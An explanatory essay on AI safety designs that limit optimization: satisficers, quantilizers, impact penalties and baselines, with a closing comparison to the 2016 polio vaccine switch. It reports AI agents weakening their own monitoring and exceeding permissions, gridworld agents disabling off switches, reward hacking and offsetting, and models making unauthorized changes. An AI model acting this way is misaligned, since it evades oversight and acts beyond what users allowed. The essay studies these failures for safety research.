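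Lists of incidents cannot show how common such behaviour is. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, but Anthropic may simply have published more. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious cases. Calculating a rate would also require developers to publish how many comparable tasks ended without trouble.

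The incidents show that a harmless task does not reliably keep an agent within its permissions. Nobody gave these agents a harmful task for comparison, so we can't tell whether one would have led to the same conduct. The more urgent problem for developers is that OpenAI's main remedy in July was better monitoring, and in October the agents weakened its monitoring. The company says it is now working to make its monitors harder for models to disable.

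## Limiting how hard an objective is pursued

If a proxy becomes harmful only when optimized hard, designers could limit the optimization instead of trying to perfect the objective. Marklund and colleagues proved in 2026 that some mild degree of optimization beats doing nothing even when the objective is crude, but they did not show how to find that degree. Researchers have proposed several ways to build an agent that stops short of the maximum, the oldest of which comes from economics and was unrelated to safety.

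### Good enough

Herbert Simon, an American economist, doubted that anyone could do the calculations that economists assumed a rational person could do. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described someone selling a house who would accept $15,000. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first of at least that much, without waiting to see whether somebody would pay $25,000. Simon called this satisficing, and it saves a great deal of effort. He estimated that the next sixteen moves of a chess game could go in about 10²⁴ ways, but that a player who wanted only a good move could find one by examining fewer than 100 of them.

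A threshold can also make an objective safer. If the health department in the vaccination example aimed for 50 hours of vaccination instead of as many as possible, it would stop at the best split. But somebody has to choose the right threshold, and the Texas benchmark for special education did harm because it was wrong. The threshold also has to stay fixed. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon explained that people's aspirations rise when good options are easy to find. An AI system might find them very easily, so a threshold that rose this way would bring back the pressure to maximize that it was meant to remove.

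Even a fixed threshold does not control how an agent reaches it. The department could give 500 vaccinations by opening an evening clinic or by threatening parents, and both plans would meet the threshold. A satisficer takes whichever it considers first. People usually think of the ordinary option first, but a computer search could start with either.

One plan that meets a satisficer's threshold may be to build a maximizer. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a system able to rewrite itself could find that becoming a maximizer is the easiest way to reach its threshold, since a maximizer will do at least as well on the objective. A commenter gave an example in which it is the only way. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If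 she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine.

As a satisficer, Sally would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for ten and could expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. So Sally can meet her target only if she turns herself into a maximizer before the toss.

Other commenters replied that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to become a maximizer. They are right, and Armstrong's title is therefore too strong, but such an agent has no reason to avoid the change either. Arbital's *Mild optimization* notes that a satisficer would accept building another satisficer but may accept building a maximizer just as readily.

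Thresholds on expected values also allow absurd gambles. Sally would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. Her designers could prevent this by counting no more than nine paperclips in any outcome. But if she maximized this capped score, she might never stop checking that she had nine.

### A random choice from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that avoids some of these problems. She called it a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes how it works:

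1. Start with a base distribution, a set of plans in which each plan's weight is the probability that ordinary, trusted people would choose it.
2. Rank the plans by their expected score on the objective.
3. Keep the top fraction q, measured by weight.
4. Pick one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to its weight.

When q is 1, the agent imitates ordinary practice. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to plans in the base distribution.

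The design is meant to limit harm, and Carey (2019) proves a general form of this limit in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Let D(a) be the probability that ordinary practice chooses plan a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, and h(a) ≥ 0 the harm the plan does.

1. Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. The quantilizer drops the lower-ranked plans and multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by at most 1/q.
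2. Q(a) × h(a) ≤ D(a) × h(a)/q, because multiplying both sides by a number that is not negative keeps the inequality.
3. Adding this up over all the plans gives: expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary practice.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, scored from 1 to 1,000 on the proxy. The highest-scoring plan does 1,000 units of harm, and the others do none.

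| Agent | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice (q = 1) | 0.1% | 1 | 500.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 10 | 950.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 100 | 995.5 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With q = 0.1, the agent gets 90% of the possible improvement in score and does 1% of the maximizer's expected harm. The trade-off is this favorable partly because the scores are evenly spread. If five plans were far better than all the rest, an agent choosing at random from the top 100 would usually miss them.

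Demski and Garrabrant suggest choosing q based on how much risk is acceptable. If people will tolerate 5 units of expected harm and ordinary practice causes 1, q should be at least 0.2. They also caution that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the example, a manager who lowered q from 0.1 to 0.01 would see the score rise, and nine times out of ten would see no harm.

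The limit applies to average harm, so it does not rule out disaster. If the 1,000 units stood for a catastrophe, few people would accept a 1% chance of it just because the maximizer's chance was 100%.

### What the proof needs

Step 2 of the proof works only if h counts harm without subtracting hidden benefits. Suppose that each of the 999 harmless plans also does 1 unit of good that the objective leaves out. Ordinary practice then looks almost perfectly safe, with an expected net harm of (1,000 − 999)/1,000 = 0.001. The simple formula would cap the expected net harm of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at 0.01. But this quantilizer picks from 100 plans, one terrible and 99 slightly good, so its expected net harm is (1,000 − 99)/100 = 9.01. Carey's general version of the theorem includes a term for hidden benefits and gives exactly this figure. An organization that judges its normal practice by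 the balance of good and harm could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

Quantilizing is the best choice only when the hidden harm could be very large. If no plan could do more than 5 units of hidden harm, a maximizer could never lose more than 5, and there might be little reason to limit it. But if a plan has no weight in the base distribution, it could be arbitrarily bad.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games, changing what counted as success or what the agent was rewarded for. Agents that maximized the reward earned it without doing the intended task. A car rewarded for being far to the right stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers that learned from the higher-scoring human games did better at the intended task in all three games.

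Plain imitation of all the human games somewhat outperformed the quantilizers in the car and pinball games. A quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat it only in the hopping game. The experiments were small, with five training runs for each method. They suggest that copying people prevented most of the cheating, but it is unclear how much ranking the plans adds.

### Where the limit breaks down

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make the same kind of choice repeatedly. For example, a trader might have a 1 in 10 chance of selling heavily each day. One day of heavy selling is harmless, but three in a row cause a crash that does 1,000 units of harm. Over any three days, the chance of a crash is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm is 1 unit. If heavy selling has the highest expected profit, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose it every day. A crash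 is then certain, and the expected harm is 1,000 units, the same as for a maximizer.

The agent could instead quantilize once over complete three-day plans, which brings the limit back to 10 units. But keeping to such a limit on long tasks leaves very little room to optimize. To stay within ten times the ordinary harm over ten separate choices, q for each choice would have to be about 0.79, which is close to plain imitation.

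The limit on harm also depends on how harmful the base distribution is. If ordinary practice already causes 50 units of harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cause 500. A system that learned from the records of Peru's clinics in 1997 would have treated repeated home visits and incomplete consent forms as normal. *When to use quantilization* explains that the method assumes a teacher may forget to list some mistakes in the objective, but not the ones that teacher often makes. In Peru this assumption would have failed, because the officials who thought pressure on poor women was acceptable had no reason to avoid it or to list it as a harm.

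A model trained to imitate trusted people may choose harmful plans more often than they would. Suppose trusted staff would choose the harmful plan once in 1,000 times, but a model of them would choose it once in 100. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer may then choose it one time in ten, for an expected harm of 100 units instead of 10. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and nobody has a general answer. A participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter also called how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

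A quantilizer is also poorly suited to tasks that need a plan people almost never make, because the inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q limits brilliant plans as well as terrible ones. If ordinary researchers would find a cure for some cancer once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in ten million. Raising that chance to one-half would require q to be two billionths or less, and the limit on harm would then be at least 500 million times the ordinary level. The Alignment Forum's entry *soft optimizer* raises a similar worry about the long run. If things are likely to go badly under ordinary practice, an agent that stays close to ordinary practice probably won't prevent it.

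A quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer, though the difference is smaller than it may seem. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely hand a job over to a maximizer because ordinary people would rarely do so. But engineers now routinely train AI systems to get the highest reward they can. If one plan in twenty involves handing the job to such a system, and those plans score in the top tenth, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose one of them half the time. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

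### Milder ways to choose an answer

The answers a language model would normally give are a natural base distribution. A developer can generate n of them and keep the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as it normally is, because an answer must be among the n generated to be chosen. The expected harm from the best of ten answers is therefore at most ten times that of an ordinary answer. For the best of 60,000, the limit is 60,000 times, which offers little protection.

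Developers more often use regularization, which penalizes a model during training for moving away from its usual answers. The penalty is typically based on KL divergence, which averages the change over all the answers, whereas a quantilizer limits the change in each one. In the example with 1,000 plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. Suppose another agent can use any policy with that same KL divergence, and the 999 harmless plans all tie on the objective, just below the harmful one. The agent scores highest on the objective by choosing the harmful plan about 43% of the time, which gives an expected harm of about 430 units, compared with 10 for the quantilizer. Carey makes a related criticism of methods that pick one action by adding an imitation score to the reward, because their losses can be unlimited.

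*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea while a model is generating its answer. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one main objective and only requires the others to reach a threshold. In one test, it maximized helpfulness while requiring answers to meet a threshold for harmlessness. It beat the leading method for balancing several objectives by 22.3% in how often GPT-4 judged its answers at least as helpful.

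In the vaccination example, this would mean giving as many vaccinations as possible while keeping at least 40 hours for other care. The department would then spend 60 hours on vaccination, close enough to the best split to lose almost no true value. The minimum works well here because it protects the care that the objective left out. It would not protect a third kind of care that nobody had listed. SITAlign also maximizes its main objective, so it is less cautious than Simon's rule for several goals, which requires only that each be satisfactory. If the measure of harmlessness is flawed, a hard search for helpful answers may find harmful ones that the measure wrongly passes.

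### Aiming for a target

Quantilizers still rank plans by an objective, which may be wrong. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a project that aims to design agents without such an objective. Its researchers doubt that any single function could make a very capable system behave morally, and they think AI safety research should put much more work into agents that do not maximize anything.

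In the simplest design, the user names a quantity and a target, and the agent has to make the quantity's expected value equal the target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends this to several quantities, with a range of acceptable values for each. A clinic might ask for 400 to 500 vaccinations and 900 to 1,000 other appointments. Many plans would usually meet both targets, and the agent chooses among them using separate criteria for safety and performance.

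This improves on satisficing in two ways. An upper limit rules out the plan that gives 5,000 vaccinations, which a minimum of 400 would allow, and the choice between acceptable plans no longer depends on which one the agent considers first. But a target for an expected value has the same weakness as Sally's threshold. A plan with an even chance of no vaccinations and 900 vaccinations averages 450 and meets the target. The agent needs a further rule against plans with such variable results, and more rules for threats, false records and anything else the targets don't cover. Writing these safety criteria therefore involves much of the difficulty of writing a complete objective. They may be easier to write, because a rule such as "prefer predictable results" applies to many tasks, but this hasn't yet been shown for agents that act in the real world.

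### Is weaker optimization worth the cost?

Google DeepMind considered satisficers and quantilizers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its plan for making very capable AI safe, and did not expect either to be worth using. It accepted that cheating usually takes more optimization to find than the intended behaviour. But it objected that these designs weaken an agent's planning and actions even where there is no danger, and that this would significantly reduce performance.

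Errors could build up when an agent limits how hard it pursues an objective. Suppose a coding agent chooses at random among good options instead of taking the best, and each choice has a 1% chance of introducing a bug. After 100 choices, its program has only a 37% chance of having no bugs. Customers would probably prefer a competitor's agent that always took the best option.

DeepMind was more hopeful about limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. An agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program can learn to write easy tests if its reward depends on passing them. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training the two steps separately. An overseer rewarded tests that looked useful, and the agent's later success with the program did not affect that reward. The overseer did not have to notice the trick, because easy tests don't look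 very valuable. This prevented cheating that took several steps, and the agent could still optimize fully within each step.

A simple version of the method might produce agents that cannot plan far ahead, and a very powerful agent could still learn to exploit the overseer's approval. But according to DeepMind, most of these approaches had not been tried on the most advanced systems, and this method was the notable exception. The judgement against quantilizers is therefore a forecast based on how they work, since nobody had measured their drawbacks in such a system.

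The forecast is convincing for a general assistant, where most steps are harmless and customers pay for quality. It is less convincing for work such as running an electricity grid, where ordinary practice is already good and a rare mistake could be disastrous. Taylor also proposed a version that limits the agent's effects only in a chosen area. A grid operator could use it to restrict changes to safety settings while leaving the agent free to optimize the maintenance schedule. This would avoid much of the uniform loss of performance that DeepMind predicted.

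### The same limit for good and bad aims

The limit on a quantilizer's expected harm depends only on q and the average harm of ordinary practice. The objective determines which plans rank highest, but the limit holds for every possible ranking, even if someone wrote the objective to cause harm.

Among the 1,000 plans, an objective that aims at harm ranks the harmful plan first, and so does a benevolent objective that badly overrates it. A maximizer does 1,000 units of harm with either objective. A better benevolent objective might rank that plan near the bottom, and a maximizer would then do no harm. With q = 0.1, the expected harm is 10 units for the first two objectives and 0 for the third. The aim can still matter, but it changes the expected harm by at most 10 units instead of 1,000.

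The choice of objective affects the benefits of mild optimization more than its safety. Even mild optimization of a harmful objective usually makes things worse, so a good objective is needed to justify optimizing at all. We expect mild optimization to do little damage because ordinary practice is safe.

Ordinary practice may be easier to check than an objective, because an organization can search its records for harm. But records can miss rare disasters. If staff choose the harmful plan once in 1,000 decisions on average, there is a 37% chance that the last 1,000 decisions don't include it. The organization would then wrongly conclude that ordinary practice causes no harm, and that multiplying this harm by ten would still result in none.

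## Limiting side effects

Quantilizers limit how hard an agent pursues its objective. Designers could instead let an agent pursue its objective hard but penalize it for whatever else it changes. The vaccination objective gave no weight to other care, and listing everything else people value would take far too long. An impact measure is a single penalty meant to replace that list.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the general form as

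U = u − μR

where u is the score on the task, R is the size of the agent's impact and μ is the weight on impact. One of their examples is the task "cure this person's cancer", which a very capable system could complete by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. A penalty on impact should discourage such plans even if nobody has thought of them.

### Measuring a change

To measure an agent's impact, designers must choose a baseline to compare the world with, a choice *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed as a challenge. The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can go wrong in a simulated gridworld, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the sushi after the customer eats it,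 so an agent penalized for departing from the starting state takes the dish away. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

Designers must also decide how to measure the difference from the baseline. Krakovna and her colleagues count lost options. Let reach(x, y) be the highest expected value of γ^N that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y and γ is a number between 0 and 1. It equals 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. If c is the current state and b the baseline state, then:

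relative reachability penalty = average over all states s of max(reach(b, s) − reach(c, s), 0)

In another gridworld, a box blocks the way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. Even then the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the starting state is therefore the same for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one.

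Relative reachability penalizes the corner route more. Suppose there are 100 possible states, and we set γ to 1 so the penalty depends only on whether the agent can reach each state. If pushing the box right makes 10 states unreachable and pushing it into the corner makes 60 unreachable, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.6. With a weight of 10, the agent loses 5 more points by pushing the box into the corner, which outweighs a couple of extra steps at 1 point each. In the experiment, agents with this penalty learned to take the longer route.

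Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, extend the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but must remain about equally able to pursue. Let Q_i(s, a) be the best score it could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing:

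penalty(s, a) = the sum over all i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The weight is λ, and the scale is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter.

In one of their gridworlds, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, but an off switch shuts it down before it gets there unless it disables the switch. Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 to a running agent and nothing to one that is off. Disabling the switch then changes their values by a total of 16. If the penalty is 0.1 points per unit of change after scaling, the agent would lose 1.6 points to gain 1, so it lets the shutdown happen.

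In tests by Turner and his colleagues, an agent that planned ahead with a perfect model of its world achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds, compared with three for relative reachability. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it missed the delayed effect of disabling the switch. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough. Turner and his colleagues suggest that this works because breaking things interferes with many different goals.

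### Tests beyond small grids

It soon becomes impractical to calculate which states an agent can reach. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewarded an agent for staying able to complete possible later tasks. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with only three boxes and three coins, but a neural network that approximated it still reduced side effects on that puzzle from 3 per attempt to about 1.

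*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. An agent can disrupt a pattern just by approaching it. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to this game, using a single auxiliary goal that a neural network produced from random exploration. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which the task reward ignored.

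| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The penalty reduced performance less than one might expect. A cruder penalty on every changed cell left fewer side effects in two of the three tasks without random new cells, but it usually earned no reward in the fourth task, where new cells appeared at random. The figures are rough, since another set of runs on the first task left just over half the side effects instead of 28%. The researchers also tested agents on the same levels the agents had trained on, and at high penalty weights the agents stopped moving.

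*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the method to language models playing text adventure games, in which players can lie, steal and betray people to get ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored each action on matters such as honesty and fairness. The penalty added up how far these scores differed from those of a safe baseline action.

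The weight changed automatically during play. With a target of 10% violations, each avoidable violation raised the weight by 0.09 and each step without one lowered it by 0.01, so one violation in ten steps would leave the weight unchanged. In one game, the rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9%. Average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, though that drop could be due to chance.

This is encouraging, but the method requires someone to notice violations after they happen. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that limiting the long-run rate of violations works poorly for rare catastrophes. The games also had no option to do nothing, so the baseline was whichever action involved the fewest violations. A model therefore had to make the moral judgements that an impact measure was meant to avoid.

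Developers have a simpler version of the same idea for agents that use software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard called POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A common standard for connecting models to tools also lets developers label a tool "destructive", but the label is only advisory.

### Undoing the cure

An impact penalty creates a particular problem for benevolent objectives, because the intended result is a large change. Suppose a patient will die this week without treatment. An AI system earns 100 points for a cure but loses 2 points for every week the world differs from how it would have been if the system had done nothing. Its expected totals over 30 weeks are as follows.

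| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure the patient | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Cure the patient, then kill the patient after a week | 100 | 2 | 98 |

Changing the weight doesn't help, because one week of any weekly penalty adds up to less than thirty weeks of it, so killing the patient always scores higher than leaving the patient alive. Researchers call this behavior offsetting, and Arbital's *Low impact* lists it first among the difficulties of asking an AI system to cure cancer with minimum impact.

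In 2018, Krakovna and her colleagues tested an agent that earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Under several versions of a penalty for side effects, measured against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. It scored 0 out of a possible 1, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

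The same incentive would make an agent with a harmful aim less harmful. If an agent earns its reward by stealing a file, the penalty gives it a reason to return the file afterwards. Offsetting is mainly a danger when the aim is good, because the agent then has a reason to undo the benefit it produced.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's solution is the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The system loses 2 points once for the cure. Killing the patient later would lose it another 2, because the patient would now live if the system did nothing. The system therefore scores 98 if it leaves the patient alive, compared with 96 if it kills the patient.

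But this baseline also removes the agent's incentive to reverse an action that will cause harm. In an example from Krakovna and her colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it.

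Doing nothing can also be dangerous partway through a task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a system that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash. A surgical robot that stopped halfway through an operation would receive no penalty under the stepwise baseline, although the patient might bleed to death.

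Krakovna and her colleagues prefer to keep the original baseline and reward every state in which the task is complete. If the system earns 5 points for each week the patient is healthy and loses 2, thirty weeks of health are worth 90 points and one week is worth 3. Lindner and colleagues identify three costs:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real harm. The system might lock the patient indoors to prevent infection.
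- Many tasks, such as running a clinic, have no finished state to reward.
- The system keeps earning points only while it runs. Shutting it down after ten weeks would cost it 60 points, which gives it a reason to resist.

They propose a baseline that would discourage the agent from interfering with the consequences of success but leave it free to clean up everything else. This would require a map of what causes what, and they have no general method for tasks without a clear end point.

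Armstrong and Levinstein suggest requiring the world in which the system cures the patient to resemble one in which the system was never switched on and the patient recovered anyway. The patient's survival would then not count as a deviation, but killing the patient afterwards would count as a large one. This comparison works only if success without the system is reasonably likely. One patient may recover unexpectedly, but nobody knows what the world would look like if all cancers vanished by luck within a year. The method therefore suits modest benefits better than the very large ones people hope to get from advanced AI.

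"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" also describes a way to allow one large change. Two AI systems each calculate one coordinate for a laser that will deflect an asteroid. Each is designed to consider only the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser will miss, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. Together they save the Earth, but the method fails if either can observe that the other is running.

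### Which changes count

Not every change is harmful. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too. To fix this, designers have to specify which changes are bad, but an impact measure was meant to spare them most of that work.

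Armstrong and Levinstein hope to replace judgement with quantity by tracking millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. A system could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. This method might detect a takeover, but it could miss a smaller harm that matters a great deal, such as the loss of trust in health workers after India's sterilization campaign.

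The choice of baseline is also a moral choice, because a penalty for departing from the status quo favors people who are already doing well. Such a penalty makes most sense if people have already arranged the world roughly as they want it. That is a fair assumption about the furniture in a living room, but a poor one about malaria or poverty, which benevolent programs exist to reduce.

Designers can avoid some of these judgements by asking what the user permitted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. All the requests were harmless, and the test counted any change the user had not authorized. For example, if a user asked an agent to reply to a customer about an outage and the agent also commented on an internal ticket, the comment would count.

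The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful. Those figures include ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question and any change was unauthorized. On clear requests, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. Ability did not explain the differences between models. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both completed about 88% of tasks, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%.

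Whether an agent has permission for an action is separate from how large the action's effects are. An impact measure would barely register an unrequested comment on a ticket, which is small and easy to delete, while a user may knowingly authorize the deletion of a whole project. Permission is probably the better test for office work. It is less useful in medical research, where nobody can list every acceptable step in advance, and it protects only the people whose permission the agent needs. Officials authorized the sterilization campaigns in India and Peru, but the patients often had no real say.

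### Power and change

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for becoming either more or less able to pursue its auxiliary goals. Although people rarely mind if a helpful system becomes more capable, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli included gains because of cases like the off switch. Staying on increases what an agent can do, so a penalty that counted only lost options would not discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Relative reachability failed their off-switch test for this reason.

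The distinction between penalizing an AI system's effects and penalizing its gains in power matters for benevolent objectives because a system doesn't always need much power to do a lot of good. Suppose a system could cure 1,000 patients either by sending treatment plans to their doctors or by seizing control of the hospital's computers. A penalty on changes in the patients' health would be the same for both plans, since the patients recover either way. But seizing the computers would also help the system with many other goals, so a penalty on gains in its power would discourage that plan without discouraging the cures.

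A penalty on change can even encourage an agent to gain power. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful system could take over the world and then set every measured quantity to any value. They hope the penalty would stop it before it got that far.

Existing measures do not cleanly distinguish gaining power from making changes. Curing a patient makes the agent better able to pursue any auxiliary goal that involves a living patient, so attainable utility preservation penalizes the cure. Krakovna and her colleagues noted in 2018 that penalizing gains can hinder desirable change.

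Empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future surroundings, comes closer to measuring power alone. But an agent that destroyed a vase and gained some sushi might have as much control as before, so penalizing empowerment could miss the damage. Designers would need to limit both power and damage. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes estimating empowerment from records of what agents do, which could help with monitoring. It also warns that developers could use the same measure to make agents more capable.

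### The weight for a good aim

Designers still have to choose how heavily to penalize impact. They could start with a penalty so high that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might jump straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

This is more likely when the intended benefit is large. Suppose an agent can do nothing, follow a modest plan with a task score of 60 and 6 units of side effects, or follow a drastic plan with a task score of 100 and 60 units of side effects. Suppose the measure also counts the intended benefit as impact, at a fixed amount for each point of task score.

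| Impact counted per point of benefit | Agent does nothing | Agent chooses the modest plan | Agent chooses the drastic plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weight above 10 | 0.74 to 10 | Below 0.74 |
| 1 | Weight above 0.91 | 0.43 to 0.91 | Below 0.43 |
| 10 | Weight above 0.099 | 0.088 to 0.099 | Below 0.088 |

Filtering spam barely changes the world, so it resembles the top row, where designers have plenty of room for error. Curing a common disease is more like the bottom row. Designers who started at 1 and kept halving the weight would go straight from 0.125, where the agent does nothing, to 0.0625, where it chooses the drastic plan.

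Armstrong and Levinstein recommend capping the task score at a level that is fairly easy to reach. If the score can't exceed 60, the drastic plan scores no higher than the modest one, so the agent chooses the modest plan at any weight between zero and 0.099. But designers have to decide how much benefit is enough. Many people would object to a cap that left patients untreated, even if they would accept a spam filter that stops at "good enough".

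One advantage of a good aim is that people can usually describe the benefit they want more precisely than all the harms they fear. They can therefore try to exempt that benefit from the penalty, which would move a cure from the bottom row to the top. Exempting a large benefit is hard, as the attempts to prevent offsetting show. A harmful aim doesn't raise this problem, because nobody needs the agent to succeed and any penalty weight high enough to stop it is sufficient.

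A good aim therefore makes an impact penalty harder to set, and the difficulty grows with the benefit people hope for. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the system could instead ask its designer when the penalty is high. For a task such as curing a disease, that seems more sensible than relying on one number to separate a great benefit from a disaster.

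## Which safeguards carry over between public programmes and AI systems

Quantilizers and impact measures build the limit into the agent's calculation. Public programmes rely more on external limits, such as conditions that must hold before work starts, patients who can refuse, and officials who can stop the work. The 2016 withdrawal of a polio vaccine was a global test of conditions set in advance.

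### Ten conditions for withdrawing a vaccine

Oral polio vaccine, which contains live, weakened virus, has played a key part in cutting polio paralysis by more than 99.9% since 1988, but the virus can regain its strength. It occasionally paralyses a child who receives the vaccine, and where few people are immune it can spread and start an outbreak. The vaccine in use in 2015 covered three types of poliovirus, although nobody had detected wild type 2 since 1999. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) reports that this vaccine directly paralysed around 200 to 400 people a year, in addition to those paralysed in the outbreaks it caused. Giving children the type 2 part seemed to do more harm than good.

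The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), whose partners include the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, decided to remove the type 2 virus from the oral vaccine. Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to the new version. An injected vaccine, which contains no live virus and cannot start an outbreak, was supposed to protect children from type 2 paralysis afterwards.

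The plan had two triggers and eight prerequisites. The programme asked two outside experts, Molodecky and Sutter, to evaluate the switch, and they judged that the programme had met four of the ten.

| Condition | Verdict | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| Wild type 2 eradicated | Met | Certified in September 2015 |
| No persistent type 2 outbreaks from the vaccine | Missed | Nigeria reported a type 2 virus on 28 April 2016 |
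| Stockpile of type 2 vaccine for outbreaks | Missed | 519 million doses, against 750 million in the first plan |
| Capacity to respond to outbreaks | Missed | Too little vaccine to follow the protocol |
| Surveillance able to find outbreaks | Missed | Seven went unnoticed at the time of the switch |
| Compulsory international reporting of type 2 virus | Met | In force |
| Enough of the new oral vaccine | Met | No shortages |
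| Affordable injected vaccine | Met | Donors supported poorer countries |
| Injected vaccine in every country using the oral one | Missed | 49 countries had none |
| Stored type 2 virus listed and secured | Missed | Large amounts of old vaccine remained in storage |

The second verdict is debatable. The rule covered outbreaks between March and September 2015, and staff had stopped all the ones they knew of, so Molodecky and Sutter call this condition largely met elsewhere in the evaluation. The shortage of injected vaccine, which planners knew about by 2015, is a clearer case. They went ahead with the switch when they had secured 233 million doses and were 208 million short. Reviews soon afterwards reported that the programme had largely met its conditions.

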